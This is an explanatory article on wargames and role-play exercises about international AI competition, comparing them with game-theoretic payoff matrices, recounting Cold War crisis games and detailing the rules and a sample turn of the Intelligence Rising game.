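# Strategy simulations and role-play exercises of international AI competition

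## What these exercises are and how they differ from a payoff matrix

Strategy simulations of international AI competition are games in which people play governments, technology companies and sometimes an AI system, competing to build the most advanced AI. A game typically has a starting situation, a few teams, and a facilitator who tells the teams the results of their decisions. Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge tried an early one, an unstructured role-play about AI strategy, in July 2017. It grew into Intelligence Rising, which three facilitators ran 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024, as Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) recount in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*.

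Game theorists study the same contest with a payoff matrix, a table that lists each player's possible moves and the value of every combination of moves to each player. A matrix is short and anyone can check its reasoning, whereas a role-play takes hours of many people's time and may turn out differently when repeated. A role-play is therefore worth running only for what the matrix leaves out.

### The parts of a game

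Two Prussian officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote the rules of the first modern wargame in the 1820s, and the term now also covers games that involve no fighting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) says there is no single accepted definition. The most useful one for research comes from *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022), which defines a wargame as an interactive event with human players, a scenario that immerses them, rules that bind them, and outcomes that follow from their decisions. A computer simulation of combat doesn't qualify because it has no human players. Neither does a brainstorming session, because the ideas voiced in it have no consequences, or a survey, because a respondent who ticks "retaliate" never learns what the retaliation led to. The definition does not mention war, as Tecott (2022) points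 out in *Article Review 157*, her review of the article.

Most of the AI exercises are tabletop exercises, short wargames that people play by talking, usually for between two hours and a day. Gruetzemacher and colleagues place them between decision games and full-scale wargames. In a decision game, which takes an hour or two, players respond to a prompt and explain their reasoning, but their responses generally don't change the scenario. A full-scale wargame can run for a week and take a year to prepare.

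Suppose the player acting as the American president in a tabletop exercise offers to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres if Beijing does the same. This is a free-form action, a move that players invent and describe themselves instead of choosing from a prepared list. Someone then has to decide whether the inspectors get in, what they find and whether Congress revolts. This is called adjudication. In a small exercise, the facilitator, who also runs the game and presents its events, does the adjudicating. Larger games may give the job to a separate group called a white cell.

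*Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, from CSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, classifies adjudication methods partly by how much the referees decide and how much the game's own system does, and partly by how much chance can affect the result. In some games a rulebook and dice settle everything, while in others, according to course notes from OPAnalytics, events may rest entirely on the umpire's discretion. AI exercises lean towards discretion because no rulebook covers a move that somebody has just thought of, such as the data-centre offer. This lets the facilitator's own view of the world influence the result. Tecott warns that adjudicators, short of time and with aims of their own, sometimes steer a game towards the outcome they want.

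### One matrix, and what a single number does to it

Two states, A and B, must each choose whether to race towards advanced AI or restrain themselves, without knowing what the other has chosen. Each box of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. So A should race either way, and by the same reasoning so should B. They end up with 1 each, though each would have got 3 if both had restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual racing is its only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither side can gain by changing its own move alone.

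Now lower the 4 to 2, and leave everything else as it was.

| | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A state that expects restraint now does best by restraining, and a state that expects a race still does best by racing, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A's best choice depends on the probability *p* that it assigns to B restraining. Restraint is worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. In the first matrix, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, so racing is better by one point whatever A believes.

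Cooperation can still be hard to achieve in a stag hunt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) gives an example in which the stag is worth 4 to each hunter, the hare is worth 3, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Each hunter therefore needs to be more than three-quarters sure that the other will hunt the stag before doing the same.

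Researchers disagree about which of these tables describes the AI race because they disagree about the payoff for racing alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is so dangerous, even to the leading state, that it is a "trust dilemma", the paper's name for the second table. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) expresses the argument as a formula. In its model, two states each choose to pause or race, and a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of what it built, which harms both states. The model measures this harm, *C*, relative to the benefit of winning safely, which it sets at 1.

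For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the formulas make racing the only stable outcome when *C* is below about 1.6. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. Above 8.9, only mutual pausing is stable. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt therefore correspond to different ranges of *C*, and where a state falls depends on how bad it thinks a loss of control would be. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

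No role-play could produce results this clear. But nobody has measured *C*. Roussel and colleagues treat it as given and identical for both states, and say future work should let each state hold its own belief about it.

### What the matrix settles before anyone moves

A payoff matrix fixes five things in advance: who the players are, that each acts as a single decision-maker, which moves are available, how each player values the outcomes, and what each player knows. Role-play exercises relax some of these assumptions much more than others.

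Of the things a payoff matrix fixes, role-play changes the list of players least. Roussel and colleagues include only two states, arguing that computing power and talent are highly concentrated. Intelligence Rising has four teams, two of them states and two technology companies. That list is longer but still fixed in advance, and a country without a team can act only if the facilitator speaks for it.

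A bigger problem with a payoff matrix is that it treats each state as a single mind. Roussel and colleagues list this among their model's limitations, since real policy comes out of "nested games" inside each country, and an American party facing an election may do things that make no sense for the nation in the long run. Game theory can handle a little of this. The philosopher Gregory Kavka modelled one person's inner conflict as a game between "subagents", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the idea may be useful for governments too. Suppose a commerce department wants to sell AI chips abroad freely and a defence department wants a total ban. Both prefer a licensing scheme to no policy, but each prefers no policy to the other's plan. If each insists on its own plan, the state ends up with no policy, which both departments consider worse than licensing. A matrix that has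 only the two states as players cannot show this deadlock.

Delay, distortion or deadlock of this kind is called bureaucratic friction. A role-play can show it, but only if the designers assign several people with different jobs to the same side. If one player acts alone as "China", the exercise treats the country as a single decision-maker, just as a payoff matrix does.

Friction can also come from logistics. In 1905 Major General Grierson ran a five-month British wargame of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 vessels were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. The Ministry of Defence's handbook credits the exercise with changing British plans before 1914, though this claim should be discounted somewhat because the handbook exists to promote wargaming. Still,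 a planner who had entered "Britain intervenes" as a single move in a payoff matrix would have had no reason to check how many ships were available.

The conclusion that states must race can also depend heavily on the matrix having only two moves. Suppose the first matrix had a third option, withdrawing from the contest, and that both states got 2 whenever either withdrew. A state that expected its rival to race would now do better to withdraw, for 2, than to race, for 1. Racing would no longer be the best reply to every move, and mutual racing would no longer be stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the general case under the name "optional" prisoner's dilemma. Real policies probably do not have these payoffs, because a state that withdraws does not stop its rival from racing.

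Free-form actions remove the stopping point. They also let players respond to each other over several turns, whereas players in a payoff matrix choose once and simultaneously. The moves are still limited by what the players can imagine. Admiral Nimitz told the US Naval War College in 1950 that officers there had gamed the war with Japan so often, and in so many ways, that nothing in the actual war surprised them except the kamikaze attacks.

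Designers can fix the payoffs, as in the later version of Intelligence Rising, which has formal victory conditions for each team and conditions under which everybody loses. When the brief is looser, the person playing Beijing has to work out what Beijing wants. This is more realistic than a number in a payoff matrix but easier to get wrong, and Tecott counts the portrayal of adversaries among the serious obstacles to learning from wargames.

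A player in the prisoner's dilemma needs to know only its own payoffs, because racing is best whatever the other side does. In the stag hunt, A's best choice depends on what A thinks B will do, which depends on what B thinks the game is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that, so far, only Washington appears to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence. If so, the two governments may have different payoffs in mind. A matrix with one set of agreed numbers cannot represent that difference, but an exercise can, because two teams that sit in separate rooms and may act in secret can misread each other for a whole afternoon.

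This openness makes it harder to tell why an exercise ended as it did. A modeller who changes a payoff from 4 to 2 knows exactly why the answer changed, but when a role-play ends in a treaty, the cause might be the scenario, a persuasive finance minister, the facilitator's ruling in the second hour, or luck.

### What people run them for

How much that drawback matters depends on what the organisers want to learn. Elizabeth Bartels, a gaming researcher at the think tank RAND, distinguished four purposes for games that inform policy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise these purposes.

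- **System exploration** draws out experts' mental models of a problem and of how it might develop. An organiser might ask which officials would have to agree before a government could halt a training run.
- **Alternative conditions** games compare the decisions that players make in different circumstances, for instance with and without a reliable way to inspect the other side's data centres.
- **Innovation** games look for options that depart from the status quo, so free-form actions are close to indispensable.
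- **Evaluation** games judge what players do against a standard set beforehand.

The second purpose is the closest to an experiment and the most demanding. *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (Goldblum and Reddie, 2023) explains that it requires many runs of the same game, with players assigned at random and a single condition changed between two sets of runs. The paper also points out that a single run shows one possible future and gives no reason to think it is the most likely one. This may matter little for system exploration or innovation, where one good idea or one overlooked obstacle is useful however it was found.

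Judging whether a game's findings apply to a real government requires two further concepts. Ecological validity is the degree to which people behave under test conditions as they would in the real setting, and external validity is the degree to which a study's findings hold outside it. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues claim that ecological validity is the special strength of wargames. Researchers dispute whether it is enough to secure external validity. Kesten Green has tested role-play against game theory on the narrower question of forecasting.

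Teaching is a separate purpose, and it affects how a game is designed. Tecott observes that an instructor who wants students to fear escalation has reason to build a game that escalates, while a researcher measuring how often players escalate has good reason not to. In a 1966 manual for the US Naval War College, quoted by the Ministry of Defence, Francis McHugh advised designers to aim a game at either giving players experience or giving commanders information, because in practice one had to come first. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching game, but argue that its open-ended actions also make it useful for exploring plausible futures.

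## Cold War crisis games and what their players learned

Political role-play of this kind first took hold at RAND, whose staff also worked out much of the theory of nuclear deterrence. In the early 1950s RAND's mathematicians and social scientists disagreed about what nuclear weapons would do to war and international politics, and they created the "Cold War Games" to study the question. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in the games and the social scientists held back, as Emery recounts in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021). Both groups worked for the same employer on the same question, so their different choices are a reason to doubt that one game can show how a state would behave.

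RAND's gamers first tried to put numbers on political and economic factors so that they could calculate which strategy was worth more, but they gave this up early. *Political Gaming* (1959), a lecture that the MIT political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield gave at the US Army War College, explains that they thought a formal payoff would oversimplify the world and confuse their judgement of the strategies. *Some Observations on Political Gaming* (1959), by the RAND social scientists Goldhamer and Speier, recommended political games for teaching, for testing strategies before they were tried in real life, and for finding problems that needed more research.

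Some academics still used numbers in their games. Harold Guetzkow at Northwestern University gave each team measured amounts of national resources and had the teams play invented countries, so that the results would not simply repeat the players' ideas about how Russians behave. Bloomfield wanted players to use those ideas because he hoped to prepare people for real crises and test policies in advance. AI exercises that name the United States and China follow his approach.

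### Inside an MIT game

Bloomfield ran his first game in September 1958, with ten teams. His second, Polex II, had only two teams and lasted three and a half days in September 1960. Its scenario began with a revolt against a pro-Western government in a developing country. The rebel leader had earlier asked the American ambassador for support but had not received it. When fighting broke out, Moscow backed the rebels at once, and the government blamed a Soviet conspiracy and appealed to Washington.

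Seven people played the United States and seven played the Soviet Union, most of them well-known diplomats or scholars. Each team had a chairman, a military adviser and a rapporteur. The Soviet team had to do what the Kremlin would probably do, but the American team could choose whatever strategy it thought best, even one that no administration of the day would have considered.

The teams had no direct contact. In each of four move periods, which lasted about a third of a day, a team worked out its strategy, guessed at the other side's motives and wrote down its moves. The moves went to a control group of two umpires and five consultants, the equivalent of what later games call a white cell. This group decided whether the moves were plausible, acted for every other country, added events of its own and sent both teams a new situation. The umpires could also leak one team's secrets to the other.

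In Polex II, neither team wanted a military confrontation, but the organisers wanted to study decisions about using force. During the second night, the umpires moved the clock forward by thirty days and told both sides that their positions would erode badly unless they at least considered sending troops. The game ended in hostilities. *The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) describes this and quotes an umpire who felt that the control group had only sped up a crisis that was coming anyway. That may be true, but anyone who knew only how the game ended would conclude that the scenario led to war, when the players had spent two days trying to avoid it.

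Bloomfield considered the misunderstandings between the teams among the most intriguing results. One participant was struck by how long a team could keep playing a strategy that its enemy did not understand. Bloomfield concluded that pure game theory was only partly relevant to games like this and "can even be misleading".

MIT had run nine games by early 1965, with 148 senior participants. Barringer and Whaley (1965), in *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, collected answers from 82 of them. Fifty-seven said they had learned something, though Barringer and Whaley thought the games mostly made people more alert to things they already knew. Players also rated the games from 0 to 6 for various purposes. Among the uses in research and policy planning, they rated the games highest for discovering policy alternatives that nobody had anticipated (4.2) and joint lowest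 for working out how other countries would probably react to an American move (3.4).

These opinions come from players who had enjoyed a few days at a country house, and the institution that ran the games also ran the survey, so the complaints may be more informative than the praise. Of the 74 people who named something unrealistic, 38 pointed to the way the control group had guided events, twice as many as made the next most common complaint. Twenty-five of 77 players said they had been more willing to take risks than they would have expected, while only nine said they had been less willing.

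### Schelling's argument and Levine's objections

In 1964 Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones, who all had RAND connections, argued about crisis games in a series of drafts they sent through RAND's internal mail (*Crisis Games and RAND*, 2007). Levine criticised the games, and Schelling and Jones defended them. Schelling, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, is best known for his work in game theory, so his defence did not come from any dislike of formal models. Levine thought the drafts were still relevant decades later and republished them as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

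Schelling's central argument is that an analyst listing everything the enemy might do cannot include a move that would never occur to the analyst. Working longer doesn't solve this, nor does adding colleagues who share the same information and sit through the same discussion. A second team in another room, with its own aims, does help, so Schelling's definition of a game requires at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows what the other is planning. Some recent AI exercises apply the same idea by having a person play the AI.

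He also argued that the sender of a message is a poor judge of how obvious it is. Someone who hides a face in a drawing can't help seeing it, so the only way to learn how hard it is to find is to show the drawing to somebody else. Governments have this problem whenever they signal. If Washington moves a few ships as a warning, the officials who chose the ships know what the movement means, so they can't easily judge whether Moscow will notice it. A team that knows nothing of the plan can at least show whether one set of intelligent strangers would understand the message.

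The argument shows that an opposing team can supply moves an analyst has missed, but not that a real opponent would make them. Two teams of American professors may well overlook the same possibilities. Umpires also have to accept a surprising move. In 1958, MIT students playing one of the games anticipated a rebellion by French settlers and soldiers in Algeria. The umpires questioned whether this was plausible before the rebellion took place.

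Bloomfield suggested testing how much the opposing team contributes by giving the same problem to a game, to a group of planners round a table and to "one mad genius in a closet", then comparing the results. By 1961 he was planning to have another institution repeat Polex II, ideally alongside a round-table discussion of the same crisis. This comparison would help to separate the effect of having an opponent from the effect of isolating clever people in a house for three days to work on a hard problem.

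Levine's first objection was that a game distorts its players' sense of probability. Levine argued that the crisis they played comes to seem more real than those they didn't, and that they may start to treat a plausible story as a likely one. Barringer and Whaley tested for a similar effect. They asked 14 questions about hypothetical crises taken from the earlier MIT games, and compared the answers of people who had played the relevant game with everyone else's. They found no significant difference, and concluded that playing does not narrow anyone's view of a similar crisis. This is weak evidence, because only 8 to 17 respondents had played any one game, and a test with so few people can detect only a large effect. The result is also in some tension with another of their findings, that 77 per cent of respondents expected a decision-maker who had played such a game to see more alternatives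 in a similar crisis. If the games had widened players' thinking, their answers to the 14 questions might have differed from everyone else's.

Levine's second objection was that games run on "ersatz history" and "ersatz people". Designers make up how the scenario departs from the present, and the players are not the kind of people they pretend to be. He thought this damaged games even as a source of hypotheses, the modest use most defenders fall back on.

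Jones answered the point about history by arguing that a designer can start from the disputes in today's newspapers and add only future equipment, because most disputes last. He correctly expected the Arab–Israeli conflict and the dispute between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus to continue to 1970. He admitted that the method was imperfect, but said that he could think of worse ones, such as fighting the last war again. His method suits a scenario set a few years ahead in a familiar dispute. It helps much less when the new equipment changes the dispute itself, which is the usual premise of a game about advanced AI. A fifth of the MIT players who listed unrealistic elements complained about the assumptions and projections in the scenarios, and Barringer and Whaley noticed that players who had to imagine a changed world tended to fall back on their assumptions about the present one.

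Bloomfield conceded that "culture-bound Americans" might not react as Soviet leaders would, however dramatic their acting, and he suggested recruiting nationals of the countries concerned. This objection only partly applies to Schelling's argument, because a team can think of something the analyst overlooked without resembling the Politburo. It applies fully when a game is used to predict what the Politburo would probably do.

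Levine also feared that officials would mistake games for evidence. If a game report contains a sentence that could pass for a policy conclusion, he wrote, there is "a substantial chance that it will be so read". Even a game that gets details right can help persuade a government to do something disastrous. Bloomfield told the War College that Japanese planners had gamed the coming attack on the United States in the summer of 1941, had predicted some of the later American proposals with great accuracy, and had apparently used the results to speed up their preparations for war.

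A 1956 RAND game included the withdrawal of small Soviet contingents from Germany, a split in NATO over using force against Egypt, and rapid Soviet technological progress, all of which were soon reported in the newspapers. Bloomfield called such anticipations startling. But he did not list the players' failed predictions, so there is no way to tell whether the games did better than chance or an attentive newspaper reader. He remained uncertain about the games' predictive value and thought they were more useful for exposing hidden assumptions.

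### The Vietnam games of 1964

The most famous forecast from a Cold War game concerned Vietnam. The Pentagon's Joint Wargames Agency, which reported through the Joint Chiefs of Staff, held games codenamed SIGMA in 1964, the year before the United States began its sustained bombing of North Vietnam. The teams ruled out a nuclear attack and ended up in a quagmire. The North Vietnamese side countered every American move, despite the deaths and ruined infrastructure. According to an account by the writer Jonathan Keats, quoted in Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers*, the players foresaw a political crisis in the United States and no plausible path to an American military victory.

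A payoff matrix would have needed a figure for how much bombing Hanoi would endure before giving in, and would probably have left out American domestic politics. The forecast from the SIGMA games also depended heavily on one judgement, that North Vietnam would keep fighting almost regardless of its losses. If the players on the North Vietnamese side had believed that Hanoi would give way, the same rules could have produced an American victory. Their judgement was correct, which is part of why people still talk about the games.

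Washington escalated anyway. In an interview with Harvard Political Review, the political scientist Reid Pauly blamed the way the findings were passed to the president. The agency relied on the Joint Chiefs to deliver its conclusions, but Lyndon Johnson had largely stopped listening to them. He also made little use of the National Security Council's staff, preferring to talk things over with people he trusted at informal Tuesday lunches. Ordinary bureaucratic friction thus blocked a warning from the government's own exercise.

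It may not be the whole explanation. Ludvik (2019) notes in *Article Review 120* that the players in American wargames of the period included McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser to both Kennedy and Johnson. If Bundy knew how the Vietnam games had ended, he could have told Johnson. Johnson might also have heard the result and discounted it. Levine had just been arguing that a game's outcome was no evidence, and an official who agreed with him would have had a respectable reason for ignoring SIGMA.

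### What the archives show about nuclear restraint

Pauly (2018) made the most systematic use of these games in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examining the records of 26 American political-military games played between 1958 and 1972 to find out why players who could have launched nuclear weapons decided against it. The records suit this question unusually well because they include the players' long debates afterwards about their decisions. Officials who declassify such files also tend to withhold weapons' capabilities more than players' conversations, whereas a real president's deliberations about nuclear war can stay secret for decades.

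Pauly sorted the players' explanations by type, and a game could count under more than one. Fear of retaliation appeared in 12 games. Players said in nine games that nuclear weapons were unnecessary or would not work well, and in eight they worried about their country's reputation. Ethical reasons appeared in only three games, and concern about precedent in one.

Ludvik reviewed the article favorably but showed that its counts leave much unresolved. Fear of retaliation was the only reason given for restraint in five games, and impracticality was the only one in the first SIGMA game of 1964. The other reasons never appeared alone, so the records cannot show whether concern about reputation would have restrained anyone by itself. He also found about a quarter of the classifications debatable. In one 1972 game, players said both that nuclear weapons had no real role in such a limited conflict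 and that using them might lead to escalation. Pauly counted this as fear of retaliation, but it could equally have been counted under both that and impracticality.

Players' restraint is weak evidence unless we know how much the game tempted them to use nuclear weapons. Ludvik gives the example of Polex I, which the study's appendix describes only as a "Poland crisis", and asks whether nuclear weapons were ever a serious option in it. Bloomfield's lecture partly answers this. Polex I was his 1958 game, it began with a coup against the Polish regime, and he concluded from it that a crisis on the front line of the Cold War need not lead to hostilities. If the teams never fought, it isn't surprising that nobody used a nuclear weapon. DETEX, one of MIT's games about deterrence, is much better evidence because its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and free of risk as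 possible, and the American players still could not see how using them would prevent further attacks.

Ludvik takes the rarity of ethical arguments as evidence against the "nuclear taboo", the theory that leaders refrain from using nuclear weapons because they feel it would be wrong. This inference is a little hasty, because someone who is appalled by an option may find it easier to tell a room full of officers and officials that it wouldn't work than that it would be wrong. The title of Emery's article about RAND, *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, reflects this difficulty.

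The archive has biases as well. Pauly and his co-authors later warned that the design of old games, the way people recorded them and the choice of what to declassify can all affect the conclusions. Tecott adds that anyone using such records needs to know how far the designers were trying to teach. Nobody can correct for the organisers' influence on the 26 games without knowing whether they steered each one, and in which direction.

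The Cold War games offer a little direct testimony on whether players behave as they would in office. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in games that Schelling designed, remarked that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". He was very well placed to compare the two, but he was only one man, and he probably recognised the atmosphere and the arguments. His remark does not establish that players and officials would reach the same decisions. Modern experimental wargames, such as the International Crisis Wargame, approach the question by repeating one scenario with many groups.

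Who plays seems to matter. Stanford undergraduates played games like these in the 1960s, and Pauly found that the senior officials were much more cautious about nuclear weapons than the students were. The groups played at different times and places, so some of the gap may come from the games themselves. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that an exercise with students playing presidents could make the world look more dangerous than it is.

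## Intelligence Rising: the rules and how a turn is played

A game's rules can also make the world look more dangerous than it is, and so can its umpires, as in Polex II. The umpire has somewhat less discretion in Intelligence Rising. Since 2019 the game has had fixed teams, dice and a diagram of the technologies that players can develop, so anyone can work out part of the rules' effect before a game begins.

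### From three players to a charity

Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) played the first version in July 2017 with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The three-player game "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page. Avin then developed it with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher.

For two years, Intelligence Rising had almost no rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 sessions, with 3 to 70 participants. Players chose their own roles, which ranged from heads of government to campaign groups and the United Nations, and could attempt anything. To stop them playing too safe, the designers suggested that one action in ten be something the player thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening in reality.

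In one game in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in the game, unemployment was 17.1 per cent, a basic income kept most people content, there was an AGI of uncertain safety, and China planned to build a small city on Mars. The facilitator alone decided how fast technology advanced and what effects the players' actions had, so the unemployment figure was based only on one person's view of the world.

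So much freedom made it hard to find patterns across games. In September 2019 the designers and a wider group of collaborators spent five days in Oxford turning the role-play into a tabletop game, and they held a second workshop in February 2020. Because of the pandemic, they then moved the game online and began testing that version in April. It ran on Google Slides and the chat platform Discord, and added formal conditions for winning and losing and a simpler diagram of technologies. Players started meeting in person again in 2022, often still using the online materials on laptops.

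In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", drawing on newer research about how governments could regulate the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games that used it out of their study, so the 43 games they report were all played under the older rules.

The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay now oversees the game. It registered in November 2022, according to the Charity Commission's *Technology Strategy Roleplay* page, and Avin is one of its three trustees. Its income rose from about £232,000 in the year to April 2024 to about £306,000 the year after, according to OpenCharities' *Technology Strategy Roleplay* page.

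CSER lists five versions: an online game, a tabletop role-play, an educational board game, and two free-form role-plays, one for large groups and one for AI researchers and senior decision-makers. The list does not show which are still in regular use. In March 2025 the designers preferred to play in person. Gruetzemacher told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025) that online players tended to lose interest or answer their emails. By then the companies in the game could include OpenAI or DeepSeek, and larger groups could add another technology company. The 2026 documentary *Intelligence Rising* shares the game's name but follows a wargame that the British Council's *Intelligence Rising* (2026) page credits to Marc Warner. The page does not mention the Cambridge game.

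### Teams, powers and the technology tree

The standard teams are the United States, China, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent, though Microsoft and Baidu have also appeared. In the 2019 version, each country team had a president and a defence secretary or minister, and each company team had a chief executive and the head of its AI laboratory. This allows a little bureaucratic friction within each team, but no one plays Congress, the courts or the chip companies.

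Gruetzemacher and colleagues justify the short list of teams by pointing to the earlier free-form games, in which teams that could neither develop advanced AI nor regulate the companies developing it rarely changed the outcome. This gives the choice some support, but the facilitator decided what those teams' actions achieved, and a facilitator who thinks the EU has little influence will tend to give it little in the game.

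Each team has scores for four resources: hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. It also has a stock of AI "talent", which combines researchers, data and computing power. Teams put talent into the technology tree, a diagram showing which advances depend on which. The tree in the online version has two lanes, one for systems that model language and the world and one for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments.

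Success with a basic technology unlocks products and capabilities, and eventually the next of four levels. The players' slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, show three sample cards from the first level. A general language model adds one unit of talent, a product that completes users' prompts adds one point of budget, and automated propaganda adds one point of soft power.

Radically transformative AI is at the fourth level and comes in two forms. One is AGI, which in this game means a single system that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services, the researcher Eric Drexler's idea of many specialised systems that together do the same range of work.

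The designers made AI advance faster in the tree than they expected it to in reality. They wanted players to consider that progress might be quick, and a short timeline also kept the politics recognisable, as it did in Jones's method for crisis games. The designers were later dismayed to find that this exaggerated pace was more accurate than their real forecasts.

New products also bring "concerns", such as disinformation or mass unemployment. Players can spend actions to address them, and unaddressed concerns tend to lower global stability, a shared score that starts at 7 out of 10.

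The slides give two ways to win and two ways for everybody to lose:

- A team wins if one of its four powers is 3 points above the next highest and stays there for a full turn.
- A team also wins if it safely develops AGI or comprehensive AI services.
- Everyone loses if global stability falls to 0.
- Everyone loses if any team develops one of those two technologies without sufficient safety measures.

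A turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. Most games last four to six turns, and every second turn ends with an American election. The facilitator adjusts the odds for things like unrest, the economy or foreign interference, then rolls a die for the result, but there is no equivalent roll for China.

### A worked turn

The following turn is invented, but it follows the sequence that Avin and colleagues describe, in which teams negotiate, choose public and private actions, and roll one die for each unit of talent on a project. Each team can take up to two policy actions per turn, at least one of them public, and a 5 or 6 on a six-sided die counts as a success. The slides do not include the number of successes a project needs, so one is enough in this example. A team also rolls one die for each point of power it commits to an action.

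In the fourth turn, global stability is at 5. During the negotiations, the American president asks Alphabet to pause work on the third level of the technology tree. Alphabet's chief executive agrees in return for visas for foreign researchers. Each team then commits to its choices without seeing the other teams' choices.

| Team | First action | Second action | AI talent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
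| United States | Public: issues the visas | Secret: defends Alphabet's networks (2 cyber power) | 2 on safety research |
| China | Public: builds chip factories (3 budget) | Secret: raids Alphabet's research (3 cyber power) | 2 on safety research |
| Alphabet | Public: announces the pause | Public: retrains workers whom AI has displaced (2 budget) | 1 on safety research; secretly, 4 on the third level |
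| Tencent | Public: promises a pause of its own | Secret: tries to hire Alphabet's staff (2 budget) | 4 on a new product |

The facilitator resolves everything at once. Each die has a two-thirds chance of failing, so the chance that all four of Alphabet's dice fail is (2/3)⁴, or about 20 per cent. Its secret project therefore has about an 80 per cent chance of success. The dice show 1, 3, 3 and 5, so Alphabet has its breakthrough, and the facilitator tells nobody else.

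China's raid would have a 70 per cent chance of succeeding against an undefended target. The Americans are defending this one, so the facilitator lets both sides roll and rules that China needs more successes than the Americans, which cuts its chance to 43 per cent. China rolls 2, 5 and 6, which gives it two successes. The Americans roll 1 and 6, which gives them one, so the raid succeeds.

The facilitator now has to decide, without a die roll, what the spies found. If the raid came before the breakthrough, they copied last year's work. If it came after, they have the new technology and proof that Alphabet broke its promise. The facilitator chooses the second outcome and also decides that the Americans noticed nothing.

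The retraining scheme fails on a 2 and a 4. Unemployment stays high, and stability drops to 4. Tencent's recruiters also fail, while its product and China's factories go ahead. In the election that follows, the facilitator would normally let the president's party stay in office on a roll of 3 or more, but requires at least a 4 because of unemployment. The roll is a 2, so the party loses. The US players must now speak for a president from the other party, who may not want their predecessor's agreements.

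At the start of the next turn, everyone hears about the visas, the factories, the two promises and the new president. Only Alphabet and China know about the breakthrough. Beijing could expose Alphabet, but it would have to explain how it knew. A payoff matrix with one American player cannot represent this position, in which an American company has broken the pause Washington bargained for, and China knows but Washington does not.

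The facilitator set the odds of the raid, chose what it uncovered, decided who noticed and moved the threshold for the election, so this turn was less impartial than the dice made it seem. A different ruling on timing would have left Beijing with old research and no secret to use. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game still needs a good deal of judgement on the spot, and that their facilitators handled some important matters differently, including the nationalisation of companies and the safety of the most advanced systems.

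### What the rules settle in advance

The designers set up the game so that companies outpace governments and create concerns unless governments act early. When players find regulation slow and reactive, that is partly a result of this design, although a team that acted early could still change the course of the game.

Dice rolls also represent some of the bureaucratic friction. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require one roll for opposition in Congress and another for the company's legal challenge. Full nationalisation is easier for the Chinese team. This is a reasonable reading of the two political systems, but it means that a game in which China coordinates better than the United States isn't independent evidence that China would do so in reality.

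The victory conditions also favour competition. A treaty that stops development and holds until the last turn saves everyone from an unsafe AGI, but according to the slides, no team wins for it. A team whose cyber power is 3 points ahead wins unless somebody closes the gap within a turn, and attacking the leader is one way to close it. In the two tables at the start, this corresponds to a lower value for mutual restraint. How much this matters depends on whether players try to win or to act as their character would, and according to the slides, they should do both.

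In some games, after the teams sign a treaty, the facilitator asks each one in secret whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the teams put more effort into verification. This is a sensible way to make inspections matter, but it also suggests cheating to players who might not have thought of it.

At the end of the game, before a team deploys radically transformative AI, the facilitator almost always gives it the option to wait. If the team goes ahead, a safety roll decides whether its system is safe. Teams that deploy on the same turn roll separately, and a single unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone.

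The odds that a deployed system is safe depend on the safety research that teams have done and on the facilitator's judgement. For example, if each system has a 70 per cent chance of being safe and the rolls are independent, the chance that all *n* teams deploy safe systems is 0.7 to the power *n*.

| Teams that deploy | Chance that every system is safe |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 34% |
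| 4 | 24% |

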